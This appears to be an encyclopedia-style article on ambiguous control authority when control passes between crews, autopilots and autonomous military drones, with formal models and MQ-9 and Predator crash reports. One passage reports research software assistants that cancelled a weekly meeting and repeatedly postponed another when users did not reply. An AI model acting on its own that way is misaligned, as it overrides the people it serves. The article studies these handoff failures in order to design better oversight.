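# Ambiguous control authority when control passes between crews and autonomous military systems

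## Control, authority and responsibility in crewed and autonomous systems

Control authority is ambiguous when the people operating a vehicle or weapon do not share a correct understanding of who or what is commanding it. This happens mostly while control is changing hands, such as when a pilot engages an autopilot, one drone crew relieves another, or on-board software takes over after a radio link fails. Most of these changes are routine, but when one goes wrong, the vehicle may have nobody steering it, or two parties steering it against each other. If it carries weapons, it may also be hard to establish afterwards who decided to use them.

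Armed forces have been planning for more of these changes of control. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the service's chief scientist, described a future in which control of tasks, subsystems and whole vehicles passes back and forth between airmen and software as circumstances change. Pilling's *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (2015), a review published the same month for Australia's defence science organisation, listed the transfer of authority and responsibility between people and automation among the human-factors issues developers needed to consider.

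A transfer of control occurs when command of a vehicle, function or weapon passes from one person, station or program to another. It is a handoff if both sides expect it, and a takeover if one side starts it alone, as when a pilot overrides an autopilot. In a shift handover, one crew replaces another while the system keeps operating. Official documents use these terms differently. In *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, "handover" means only the transfer of piloting control from one remote pilot station to another. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the rulebook for a large armed drone, uses both "handoff" and "handover" for that event, and "changeover" for the relief of a crew.

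### Holder, authority, responsibility

During a flight, one person normally has control, control authority and responsibility, but these can separate during a transfer. Control belongs to the person or program whose commands the system is obeying at a given moment, and an engineer with a good data log could usually work out who that was. Control authority is the right to have the system obey one's commands, which comes from rank, orders and the system's design. Responsibility is the obligation to answer for the result.

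In routine MQ-9 operations, the person at the controls is not always the one with authority or responsibility. Instructors have no immediate access to a set of controls, so even an instructor with full authority to intervene when a student makes a mistake has to do it by talking. When a distant crew launches the aircraft by satellite, the pilot in charge at the airfield remains responsible for checking the maintenance records and passing on open faults.

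Authority can be divided into separate rights. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026), on robots that work among several people, distinguishes the right to issue commands from the rights to approve them, to interrupt, and to hand over control. Software can also have authority. Pilling's glossary defines an "authorised entity" as either a human operator or a machine control element. Responsibility is harder to transfer to a machine because a court cannot punish software, a concern long known in the debate over autonomous weapons as the "responsibility gap".

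Control, authority and responsibility should match. Nobody should be held responsible for what they had no authority to command, or given authority over what they lack the means to control. Those means include time. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, requires that a supervisor be able to modify or deactivate the system or stop an attack, and have enough time to understand the incoming information first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an emergency button offers little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it well. A transfer between crew and system creates a mismatch whenever control, authority or responsibility passes before the other two.

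The Ministry of Defence's *Watchkeeper Systems Handover Certificate* (2025) records the transfer of responsibility for a British surveillance drone from one commander to another. If the handover takes place within one control station, both commanders sign the same sheet. If the aircraft passes to a different station, each commander signs a separate sheet, strikes out the lines meant for the other, and enters the other station's serial number. In this case, the incoming commander writes down the aircraft's condition from a spoken briefing. Signing the certificate and switching the radio link are separate acts, so responsibility and control can pass at different times.

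### How a crew flies a remotely piloted aircraft

A crew flies a remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) from a ground control station, a room or shelter of consoles with a radio link to the aircraft. In an MQ-9 station, the pilot normally sits on the left and flies, while the sensor operator sits beside the pilot and works the cameras and targeting laser. One pilot is the pilot in command, who has final say over the flight, and that role can change several times in a mission as pilots come and go. *Flying the RPA mission*, an Air Force account by Clausen, also describes a mission intelligence coordinator who supports the crew, image analysts who watch the video from elsewhere, and an air operations centre that decides where the aircraft goes. Because the patrols are continuous, people work in shifts while the aircraft stays up.

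Two crews in different places usually share one flight. The launch and recovery element, near the airfield, handles takeoff and climb over a direct line-of-sight radio link, then hands the aircraft to the mission control element, which may be on another continent. This second crew flies the mission by satellite and hands the aircraft back for landing. Satellite delay is a good reason for the arrangement. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a chapter by Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, puts the round trip between a command and its visible result at a second or more by satellite, which makes continuous hand-flying difficult.

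The U.S. Air Force classes the handoff between the two elements as a critical phase of flight, along with takeoff, landing and the final run of an attack. A pilot may operate the aircraft alone in quiet cruise above 2,000 feet, but during a critical phase someone qualified must also fill the sensor operator's seat. The 2023 rules also prepare crews for an arrangement in which the mission control element launches and lands the aircraft by satellite, using automatic takeoff and landing. This can remove a handoff at each end of the flight, but it means relying on software for the takeoffs and landings that the airfield crew used to fly by hand.

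Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed vehicle is programmed to do when its data link fails. Hobbs divides the event into three stages. First, the aircraft keeps following the last command it received while a timer runs. If the link is still down when the timer expires, the aircraft begins a stored procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position. When the link returns, the pilot regains control and has to make sure that any levers moved during the outage don't make the aircraft lurch.

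The timer setting is a compromise between needless returns and long flights that nobody can correct. One pilot, tired of an aircraft that kept turning for home after brief interruptions, set the timer to just short of the whole mission's length, so the aircraft could have flown on for hours under its last command. The stored procedure also goes out of date as the aircraft moves. MQ-9 crews, who call it the emergency mission, must check its status at least hourly, and Hobbs cites research in which pilots needed to update such plans as often as every ten minutes. Crews can catch mistakes during a handover as well as make them. In one case Hobbs reports, they discovered during a handover that the stored route had come to lead through terrain.

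### Directions of transfer

Control can move in five directions, and the parties available to notice a mistake differ in each.

- Person to machine: an MQ-9 pilot gives a landing to the automatic system. Once an approach in cloud has begun, the pilot may disengage it only for safety of flight or on instruction from air traffic control.
- Machine to person: the F-16 fighter has a system that takes control at the last instant before the aircraft would hit the ground, flies the recovery, and then returns the aircraft to the pilot with its wings level.
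- Crew to crew: a relief crew takes over an MQ-9 at the same consoles, one seat at a time, so that somebody is always watching the aircraft.
- Station to station: the launch and recovery element passes the aircraft to the mission control element.
- Main program to backup program: the lost-link timer expires and the on-board computer drops the current flight plan for the stored emergency one.

Two people exchanging control can ask each other questions, but when an aircraft switches from one program to another, there may be no one in contact with it. The crew then has to infer from a clock and a map which plan the aircraft is following.

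### Supervisory control and modes

In supervisory control, a machine runs a whole function, from taking in information to acting on it, while a person sets goals and steps in when necessary. Military writers describe this person as "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a person must approve each significant action. Hobbs argues that link delays and interruptions push practically every remotely piloted aircraft towards supervisory control, because an aircraft that needed constant inputs could not survive a dropped signal.

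Supervisors have difficulty maintaining situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Drawing on decades of research, the U.S. Air Force chief scientist's office found that people who oversee automation are slow to notice problems and then slow to diagnose them. Vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. A supervisor can therefore receive control instantly but need much longer to understand the situation well enough to use it.

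Modes, the settings that determine what the automation will do with a given input, make this worse. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the mode that is actually active. The MQ-9's laser has a training setting and a live setting for marking targets. The rules warn that a momentary interruption of the link can switch it from training to live, and they require crews in simulated attacks to watch the indicator continuously. A crew that missed the change would press the same control as before and fire the live laser instead of the training one.

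### An ordinary handoff in six steps

Procedures vary between aircraft, but an orderly handoff between two crews has six parts.

1. Request. One side proposes the transfer and the other agrees to it and to its timing. In an MQ-9 crew change the incoming pilot in command decides whether it is safe to go ahead.
2. Briefing. The outgoing side describes the state of the vehicle and the mission. The Air Force puts a duty on both parties: the incoming crew must make sure that it gets a briefing, and the outgoing crew must make sure that its relief knows about faults and anything unusual. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would add the actions available and the time left to respond.
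3. Matching of settings. The receiving station's levers and switches have to agree with those of the giving station, because the aircraft will respond to them from the moment of the switch. Hobbs quotes a pilot whose aircraft jumped its wheel chocks during ground checks when the receiving station had the power at 80 percent and the parking brake off. For the MQ-9, the pilot in command who gains the aircraft answers for every checklist item, whatever colleagues have reported as complete.
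4. Switch. The vehicle stops obeying one party and starts obeying the other. Hobbs describes three styles: an instantaneous change, an overlap in which both stations can send commands, and a break in which neither can, sometimes for several seconds or longer. Some aircraft used the last style when Hobbs wrote, although the US civil regulator had ruled it out for future operations in civil airspace.
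5. Acknowledgement. The receiver states that it has control and the giver confirms having let go. Pilots who share a cockpit do this with a fixed spoken formula.
6. Check of the vehicle's response. The new holder gives a small command and watches for the effect, allowing for the delay. An acknowledgement shows only that two people agree with each other. This last step shows whether the aircraft is obeying the one they agreed on.

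### Where the four failures enter

Silent disengagement occurs when automation stops controlling all or part of a system without the crew noticing. Nothing alerts the crew to the change, so they do not acknowledge it. A slight input can trigger disengagement. One driver interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of partly automated cars, said that barely tapping the brake pedal was enough to disengage the system. That driver noticed, but if nobody does, the result is a control gap, an interval in which no party believes it holds control. Two crews can create the same gap without any automation if each thinks the other is flying.

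A force fight occurs when two controllers, often a pilot and an autopilot, command opposing movements at the same time. It begins as control passes between them, when the new controller starts before the old one has released control. *Autonomous Horizons* gives the example of a pilot who wants to abandon a landing and go around while the automation continues the landing. Takeovers are especially prone to force fights because they skip the request and the briefing.

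Responsibility for an engagement usually becomes unclear at the handover briefing between crews. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from selection to effect. It can last longer than a crew's turn at the controls, so one crew may select a target and another fire. If the briefing covers fuel and altitude but leaves out who identified the target, who approved the strike and whether that approval still stands, the new crew takes over a weapon already in use without knowing whether they have permission to continue. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* recommends that every approval state what it covers, including a limited time period, which would at least show the incoming crew when a permission had lapsed.

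Crews may request a transfer of control at a bad time, even if they carry out every later step perfectly. A target may start to move or a storm may arrive just as they make the request. Machines that return control when they reach their limits have this problem by design, because they tend to reach those limits during the hardest part of the task.

Mismatched settings at step three can accompany any of the four failures and can lead the new crew to make a mode error.

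### Why testing the automation alone is not enough

In all four failures, every component can meet its specification while the people and programs together lose track of who is in command. For example, an autopilot designed to disconnect when the pilot leans on the stick may do so every time on a test bench and pass. The bench test doesn't show whether a busy pilot would notice the disconnection, which depends on the pilot, the warning light, the noise in the cockpit and the pilot's other tasks at that moment. *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (Shively, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that human factors can affect performance wherever a system relies on people to interact with another part of it. A human-in-the-loop trial, in which real operators work with the real or simulated system through a scripted mission, can expose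 the failures before an accident does. Even such a trial will miss them if the script contains no transfers of control, or only transfers at quiet moments between rested crews.

Each kind of evidence on these failures has its own weakness. Formal models give exact rules for when control should pass, but tend to assume that authority is never ambiguous. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) separates agreed handoffs from human overrides, but either the human or the machine holds authority at each step, and there is no state in which the two disagree about it. Accident reports describe real failures in detail but leave out the handoffs that went well, so they cannot yield a failure rate. They also reconstruct events afterwards, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving study, argues that post-crash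 analysis misses the nuances of the interaction as it happened. Records are also sparse for remote aircraft. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021), in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, identify a lack of incident data, and the US Army has acknowledged significant under-reporting of its own drone mishaps. Inquiries and legal texts settle who should answer for an outcome, not what the operators understood at the time. Field studies observe working crews but cannot arrange for a handoff to coincide with an emergency. Experiments can, but usually in a simulator, with short sessions and little at stake for the participants. Live trials use real vehicles in real weather, but the runs are few and the organisations that publish the results often have an interest in the system's success.

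## Formal models of who should hold control and when it should pass

A formal model defines mathematically who can command a vehicle and what causes control to pass. Engineers can use one to check a design for conflicts before the vehicle flies, or to calculate when a transfer's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Some models map the states in which a person and a machine can conflict over the same controls. Others plan a series of transfers to balance better decisions against the delay in getting them. The newest use game theory and control theory to calculate at each moment whether control should switch.

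### Degrees of authority

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, define authority as a relation between two parties and one resource, such as the steering of a robot. It comes in three strengths:

- Access: a party can use the resource, but has to wait if the other party is using it.
- Pre-emptability: a party can take the resource whenever it needs to, even from the other party.
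- Control guarantee: once a party has the resource, the other cannot take it away.

Giving either the pilot or the software a control guarantee over part of the vehicle denies the other access to that part. If the software has a guarantee over the steering, the pilot cannot steer, even when the software is not steering.

When both parties have only access, each waits for the other to release control. When both can pre-empt, they can take control from each other indefinitely, as Tessier and Dehais observed between an operator and a ground robot that had started to return home. This resembles a force fight, except that the two sides alternate instead of commanding at the same time.

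Authority can also shift during a mission. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, describe a controller that reallocates authority when a conflict arises over a shared resource. *Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* describes a system's autonomy by its competence, availability and prescription, which are roughly what it is able, free and instructed to do. It looks for conflicts in each.

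### A Petri net of a silent disengagement

A Petri net is a diagram whose nodes are either places, which stand for conditions such as "autopilot on", or transitions, which stand for events such as a button press. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A token in a place means that its condition holds. A transition can fire when its event occurs and every place leading into it contains enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts tokens in the places that the transition leads to. Mathematically, the net is a set of places, a set of transitions, and two functions that give the number of tokens each transition takes from and adds to each place.

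*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) uses one token for the autopilot's actual state and another for the pilot's awareness of it. Its basic pattern of conflict has four places: "autopilot on", "autopilot off", "pilot believes it is on" and "pilot believes it is off". The first token starts in "autopilot on" and the second in "pilot believes it is on".

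The pilot's disconnect button is a transition in the middle of the square. It moves both upper tokens to the bottom, because a pilot who presses the button knows the result. An automatic cut-off for excessive speed is a transition on the left that moves only the autopilot's token. If the aircraft goes too fast and the pilot misses the signal, the left token moves to "off" while the right one stays at "believes it is on". The result is a control gap, in which nobody is flying the aircraft but the pilot thinks the autopilot is.

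The button transition is now "dead", meaning it cannot fire, because one of the places leading into it is empty. An analyst can search a net for dead transitions mechanically, without first listing every way a pilot's beliefs might be wrong. Variants of the pattern cover an autopilot that cancels a pilot's command without the pilot noticing and a command that changes a second setting as a side effect. The modeller still has to decide which signals pilots are likely to miss, because the net shows the consequences of a missed signal but not its likelihood.

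Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot, found three such conflicts in its net, and tested ten light-aircraft pilots on them in a motion simulator. The pilots knew the purpose of the test, had learned the autopilot's logic well enough to recite it, and had practised recovering from all three conflicts.

- Climbing instead of levelling off: air traffic control told the pilots to level off below another aircraft, but near its speed limit the autopilot began to climb in order to slow down. Nine pilots met this conflict and only one kept a safe separation. The results table shows that seven never detected it, although the paper's abstract says eight. The pilots said afterwards that they had been busy entering instructions.
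- Silent disconnection: a gust pushed the aircraft over its speed limit and the autopilot disconnected. The overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm, because the system could not sound both at once. All ten pilots noticed something wrong, since they were watching the altimeter as they approached their target height, and seven corrected it in time. Their first useful action took between 3 and 37 seconds, although the remedy was to press one button.
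- Levelling off instead of descending: nine pilots met this conflict and one solved it. Only one pilot claimed to have understood what the autopilot was doing. The others thought it had broken down.

These three conflicts look alike in the Petri net, but the pilots' success rates ranged from one in nine to seven in ten. A test team can therefore use a Petri net to decide where to look for problems, but not to predict how serious each one will be. The experiment cannot fully explain the differences either, because every pilot met the conflicts in the same order and under different workloads. The method is also not guaranteed to find every conflict in a design.

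### Handing over a decision and taking it back

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first appeared in 2002) examines when control should pass between people and software that makes decisions on their behalf. Earlier methods had the software choose once whether to decide for itself or ask a person and wait. If the person never answered, everyone who depended on the decision waited too.

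Their alternative is a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that can move the decision several times. In their notation, H(5)A means that the software gives the decision to the human for five minutes and, if no answer comes, takes it back and decides. D stands for an action that gains time, such as postponing a meeting, so HDA means that the software asks the human, postpones, and then decides alone. A drone could gain time by circling.

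The expected value of asking a human for up to T minutes and then letting the software decide is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A − W(T)]

- P(t) is the probability density of the human answering at time t.
- S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by time T.
- Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the software's decisions, counting the damage from mistakes.
- W(t) is the cost of leaving the decision unmade until time t.

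The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the last term covers those in which the software has to decide. The software should take the decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the quality lost by deciding without the human. If losses from waiting don't accelerate and the human is equally likely to answer at any moment, the software should leave the decision with the human indefinitely. Gaining time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a human who is very unlikely to respond won't use the extra time and one who responds quickly won't need it.

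The researchers developed the method after a simpler one failed in their own office, where each member of the group had a software assistant that handled meetings. The first version learned from examples when to ask its user, but then waited without getting a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. After the researchers added a five-minute limit on the wait, one assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied. Another postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times.

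The replacement calculated strategies with a Markov decision process, a method that scores each possible action by its immediate penalty and its likely consequences. Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the software made at least half of the postponements. Scerri and colleagues judged its decisions consistently sensible, but they were themselves among the users, and a badly timed meeting does little harm.

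A strategy such as H(5)A is much more dangerous with a weapon, because the machine decides if the operator doesn't answer. Users of the office system could forbid the software from acting alone in chosen situations, and the planner then excluded every strategy that broke the ban. A similar rule could exclude any strategy in which a weapon fires because its operator didn't answer.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, 2026) recommend transfer-of-control strategies for today's AI agents, using models that account for permissions, whether an action can be reversed and whether a human is available. They warn that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

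### Takeover as a game between partners

The most recent models build on a game that security researchers devised to study stealthy takeovers. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) turned the contest into a partnership in which a human and a machine try to minimise a shared cost function. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) refined the model in August 2026, and *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) applied it to a small drone the same month.

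All three papers divide a task into short time steps. At each step, the human and the machine can either wait or request a switch. When the machine has control, control passes to the human if both request a switch, or with probability p if only the human does. When the human has control, control passes to the machine only if both request it, so the machine can never take over from an unwilling human. This rule excludes systems such as the F-16's ground-collision protection.

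With the machine in control, *Principled Authority Switching* recommends that the human override without its agreement when:

h/p ≤ Δ ≤ a/(1 − p), where Δ = xᵀ(CᵀP_A C − BᵀP_H B)x

- x is the state of the vehicle, in this case its altitude error and vertical speed, and xᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row.
- B and C are matrices that turn the present state into the next one under human and machine control respectively. Bᵀ and Cᵀ are their transposes, with rows and columns exchanged.
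- P_H and P_A are matrices that give the expected cost of the rest of the task if the human or the machine has control at the next step. The computer works them out backwards from the end of the task.
- Δ is therefore the expected future cost under the machine minus that under the human. A positive value favours the human.
- h is the cost of the human's request or takeover, including the effort of switching attention, and a is the cost of the machine's request. Both depend on x.
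- p is the probability that control passes when the human acts alone.

At the lower limit, the expected benefit of an attempt, pΔ, equals its cost, h. Below that limit, the machine should normally keep control. Getting the machine's agreement has a cost, a, but makes the transfer certain. Above the upper limit, that certainty is worth more than a, so the two should arrange a handoff. When the human has control, the two should pass it to the machine only if Δ + h + a is zero or less, meaning that the machine's advantage at least covers both switching costs.

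An override can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a). In the drone simulation, h was 0.3 and a was 0.2, in proportion to the size of the state, so the threshold was 0.6. The paper advises designers not to rely on an override when p is below the threshold, and to consider alerting the operator.

The published rule is wrong in that low range. With p at 0.3, it calls for an agreed handoff whenever Δ exceeds about 0.29, but a handoff carries a penalty of h + a, or 0.5. At a Δ of 0.4, the team would incur a penalty of 0.5 to avoid a loss of 0.4. The proof in Banik and Hovakimyan's *Flip-Team* compares a handoff with an override but never with leaving the machine in control. Requiring Δ to exceed h + a before any handoff would fix this.

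The papers also interpret p differently. *Principled Authority Switching* treats it as the human's inclination to intervene, and proposes estimating it by dividing past overrides by the opportunities for them. In *Flip-Team* it is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given delays and the design of the interface. The two meanings call for different remedies, since an alert might rouse an inattentive operator but won't help one whose commands the system rejects. The equations fit the second meaning better, because they penalize the human for an attempt even when control doesn't pass.

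Banik and Hovakimyan's *Flip Co-op* also has a version for a human and a machine with different objectives. While the human has control, however, their estimates of the gain or loss from switching must still match, and a pilot's and an autopilot's estimates would often differ.

All the evidence for these models comes from simulations in which a fixed steering formula stood in for the human. In the drone test, the optimal policy had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human kept control throughout and 45.6 when the machine did. Those are savings of 6 and 11 percent, not the 35 and 47 percent stated in the paper's conclusion. A simple rule that switched to the human whenever the tracking error grew too large did worst, at 55.3, so badly chosen transfers can be worse than none. In *Flip-Team*'s lane-keeping test, the optimal policy cut the worst-case cost by about 19 percent compared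 with the machine alone, but by only about 1 percent compared with the human alone.

Both simulated tasks lasted three seconds. Control of the drone switched an average of 1.8 times in that period, too quickly for any real operator to follow while also working out what the aircraft was doing.

### An illustration of when a transfer pays

A simple calculation shows how much the recovery of situation awareness matters. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the machine is struggling and costs 3 units a second in errors and risk. A human who is fully ready would cost 1 unit a second, but one who has just taken over costs 6 units a second for the first 10 seconds. The switch itself costs 5. If T seconds of the task remain, and T is at least 10, a transfer pays when:

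5 + 60 + (T − 10) < 3T

Transferring control is better only if the time left, T, is more than 27.5 seconds. With 40 seconds left, a transfer results in a loss of 95 units, compared with 120 if the machine stays in control. With 20 seconds left, the losses are 75 and 60 units, so leaving the machine in control is better even though it is the worse pilot.

If the human were ready from the start, the transfer would break even after 2.5 seconds. Recovery time accounts for the other 25 seconds, and each extra second of recovery delays the break-even point by another 2.5 seconds. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on how long real operators take to recover, which only experiments can measure.

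The Flip models have no recovery period. A designer could account for one by raising h from 5 to 55 in this example, which would give the same break-even point. But the simulated human would still steer perfectly from the first moment, so the model would leave out any danger the vehicle got into during those 10 seconds.

### Exactly one holder, known to all

The table shows how far each model departs from the usual assumption that exactly one party has control and everyone knows which.

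| Model | Two parties competing for control | Nobody in control | A mistaken belief about who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessier and Dehais | Yes, when both can pre-empt | Mentioned as a danger, but not a state in the model | Discussed as a cause of conflict, but not a state in the model |
| Pizziol and colleagues | Partly: the autopilot can cancel a pilot's command | Yes, after a silent disconnection | Yes, for the pilot |
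| Scerri and colleagues | No | Only in effect, when a request goes unanswered | Partly: the human may not know that a decision is waiting |
| The three Flip models | No | No | No |

Scerri and colleagues recognise that a person may not have read the email that hands over a decision. Their equations represent this only as a lower chance of an answer, whether the person is busy, absent or unaware. They have no term for someone who replies after the software has taken the decision back, believing the reply still counts. A remote crew that keeps sending commands after the aircraft has switched to another station would be in the same position.

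The Flip models have a single, known holder of control at every step, so they cannot reproduce a force fight or a control gap. They can help time a handoff between parties who already agree on who has control. None of the models in the table has a variable for responsibility, so they cannot determine who is responsible for an engagement that begins under one crew and ends under another.

Pizziol and colleagues used separate tokens for the aircraft and the pilot's belief, an approach that comes closest to representing the failures in real accidents. Their net covers one pilot and one autopilot, and it treats the pilot's belief as known. A version for two remote crews would need a token for each crew's belief and one for the aircraft. The researchers were also working on a version with uncertain beliefs. It would allow for the possibility that, after an automatic change, the pilot understood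 the signal, missed it, or noticed it but drew the wrong conclusion.

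## Accident reports on handoffs between remote crews and ground stations

Between 2006 and 2016, five American remotely piloted aircraft crashed after control moved from one crew or console to another. In each case, everyone involved agreed at the moment of transfer on who was taking over. The problems involved settings and information that did or did not transfer with control: a lever in the wrong position, a wrongly calibrated throttle, an altitude stored in a menu, and a warning about mountains ahead. Times for the four military flights are in UTC.

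### Levers and throttles in the wrong position

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, which the Air Force calls the MQ-9, crashed while patrolling the Mexican border near Nogales, Arizona, for U.S. Customs and Border Protection. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), addressed to that agency, traced the crash to one lever. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. On the pilot's console, the "condition lever" let fuel reach the engine in its forward position and cut it off in its middle position. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle, which locked the iris.

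Soon after a crew change at 3 a.m., the pilot's console froze, and the pilot decided to switch to the second one. The checklist called for a qualified person in each seat and told the pilot to match the second console's levers to the first before switching. The pilot did neither, and later spoke of being in a "hurry", according to extracts from the factual report in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The agent at the second console got up and left. When control passed to that console, its lever was in the middle position, and the engine stopped.

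The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but could not tell why. The second console's main display showed no engine data, since camera operators don't need any, and the same warning tone sounded for every fault. A technician heard the tone and thought it meant a lost satellite link. Unsure whether the second console had frozen too, the pilot shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure and climb. With its engine stopped, the aircraft could only glide. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The second console had been working all along, and the NTSB concluded that a pilot who had diagnosed the failure quickly should have been able to restart the engine.

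In the December 2012 crash of an MQ-9 in Nevada, the pilot's throttle was in a sensible position but sent the wrong command. Contractors had converted the ground station from the MQ-1 Predator to the MQ-9, which involves recalibrating both throttles. Two technicians each calibrated one throttle, using the same manual. The sensor operator's throttle was calibrated correctly, but the pilot's commanded full reverse thrust in every position except fully forward. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash, the manufacturer could reproduce the fault in tests only by holding the throttle fully forward during steps that called for fully back.

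Two later checks could have caught the error. A second pilot set up the station alone, two and a half hours before the crew arrived, and did not complete the throttle check. The pilot who was to fly had arranged the early setup to save time, and skipped that checklist.

The crew took over from the launch crew at 01:59 on 5 December, and for 59 minutes the aircraft flew normally, because the autopilot's altitude hold overrides the throttle. At 02:58 the pilot turned altitude hold off to descend, then eased the throttle back, and the propeller went into reverse. Turning altitude hold on again stopped this, but the propeller reversed again when altitude hold was off and the throttle was back. The pilot also faced an unfamiliar engine warning. The only direct sign of reverse thrust was its label, the word BETA, in small white letters at the side of the display. Believing the engine was at fault,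 the pilot headed for home with stall protection off. The aircraft stalled at 03:09:41 and hit the ground 49 seconds later.

BETA appeared on another crew's display on 24 November 2015. An Air National Guard crew in Syracuse, New York, was flying an MQ-9 in the U.S. Central Command area when its generator failed at about 13:15, leaving it on battery power. The home launch and recovery element was 80 minutes away and an alternate was 20 minutes away. Standing guidance required the crew to use the closer one. The rule made sense because an MQ-9 with the same kind of failure had run out of battery on its way to an emergency station, as the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a December 2014 crash describes.

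Arranging the transfer took much longer than flying there. The director who had to coordinate it was unavailable at first, and the aircraft waited near the alternate site until the radio frequencies came through at about 14:05. At about 14:32, with the aircraft at 14,000 feet, the alternate crew typed "ours" in the chat room. The Syracuse crew immediately saw BETA, the airspeed dropped to 75 knots, and the aircraft stalled. The alternate crew typed "take it back", but the aircraft had already lost its link. It fell about 8,000 feet in under a minute with neither crew in control.

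Nobody had control of the aircraft for part of the emergency handoff, and agreeing to take it back could not restore control while the link was down. When the Syracuse crew regained control by satellite, just above 6,000 feet, all three flight control assemblies had failed. The instructor steered the aircraft towards unpopulated ground. The alternate crew then explained in the chat that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong", meaning that nobody had properly calibrated the station's throttle for an MQ-9.

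The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on this loss does not establish whether a throttle pin was in the MQ-1 position or the station's electronic settings were wrong. The board could not interview the alternate crew, and nobody recovered the wreckage. The report also gives both 14:32 and 14:34 as the time the flight ended. The later time is more plausible, because the handoff, the fall and the attempted recovery all had to happen before then.

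### An altitude stored in a menu

On 7 June 2016 an experienced crew took over an MQ-9 over the Nevada range for a flight of about an hour to prepare the aircraft for a student. The launch crew and the new crew had discussed the handoff by telephone. No rule required them to mention the minimum altitude stored in the receiving station, and the new crew did not realise that it was 9,000 feet. The aircraft was flying at 8,500. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash has a timeline to the second:

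- 22:27:11. The new crew gains control.
- 22:28:19. Working through the handoff checklist, the crew changes the lost-link heading. Changing one value in that menu sends all of them to the aircraft, including the minimum altitude. The autopilot flies at the commanded altitude or the minimum, whichever is higher, so the aircraft starts to climb.
- 22:28:44. The sensor operator points out the climb. The pilot takes it for a malfunction and selects "landing configuration", which turns off altitude hold, airspeed hold and stall protection. Power drops from 100 percent to about 30 with the nose still pointing 9.5 degrees up.
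- 22:28:53. The pilot works out that the stored altitude caused the climb and decides to lower it to 8,000 feet. To avoid speeding up on the way down, the pilot cuts power to 6 percent. The aircraft is already at its stall speed.
- 22:29:05. The crew enters the new minimum. The aircraft has slowed by another 9 knots.
- 22:29:15. The pilot notices the falling airspeed and raises power to 97 percent, instead of following the stall recovery procedure.
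- 22:29:47. The aircraft hits the ground in a steep dive.

The board's summary also gives 22:29:20 as the time of impact, but that was when the crew stopped receiving data. The clock on the pilot's display froze a second later, and the recording continued for about another 26 seconds. The launch crew could watch the aircraft over a separate radio link but not command it, and they still had a picture until 3 to 5 seconds before impact.

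### A warning that did not get through

The Predator that crashed in Afghanistan on 3 October 2009 was working normally. Its crew, in California, had orders to help U.S. and Afghan troops under attack at two remote outposts. Storms had already forced them off the direct route, and they were flying it towards the outposts at 15,000 feet. Peaks within 10 miles rose up to about 18,000 feet, and the minimum safe altitude was about 20,000 feet.

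A relief crew took over at about 09:05 and turned the aircraft towards the fighting. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* found that the outgoing pilot, who was concerned about the rising ground, either had not said so clearly or had not made the new pilot understand. The two sensor operators remembered their own exchange differently. The outgoing operator recalled giving several warnings and getting a nod and a raised hand in reply, while the incoming operator recalled passing the first warning on to the pilot immediately. The investigation board concluded that nobody had mentioned the rising ground to the new pilot during the first 13 minutes.

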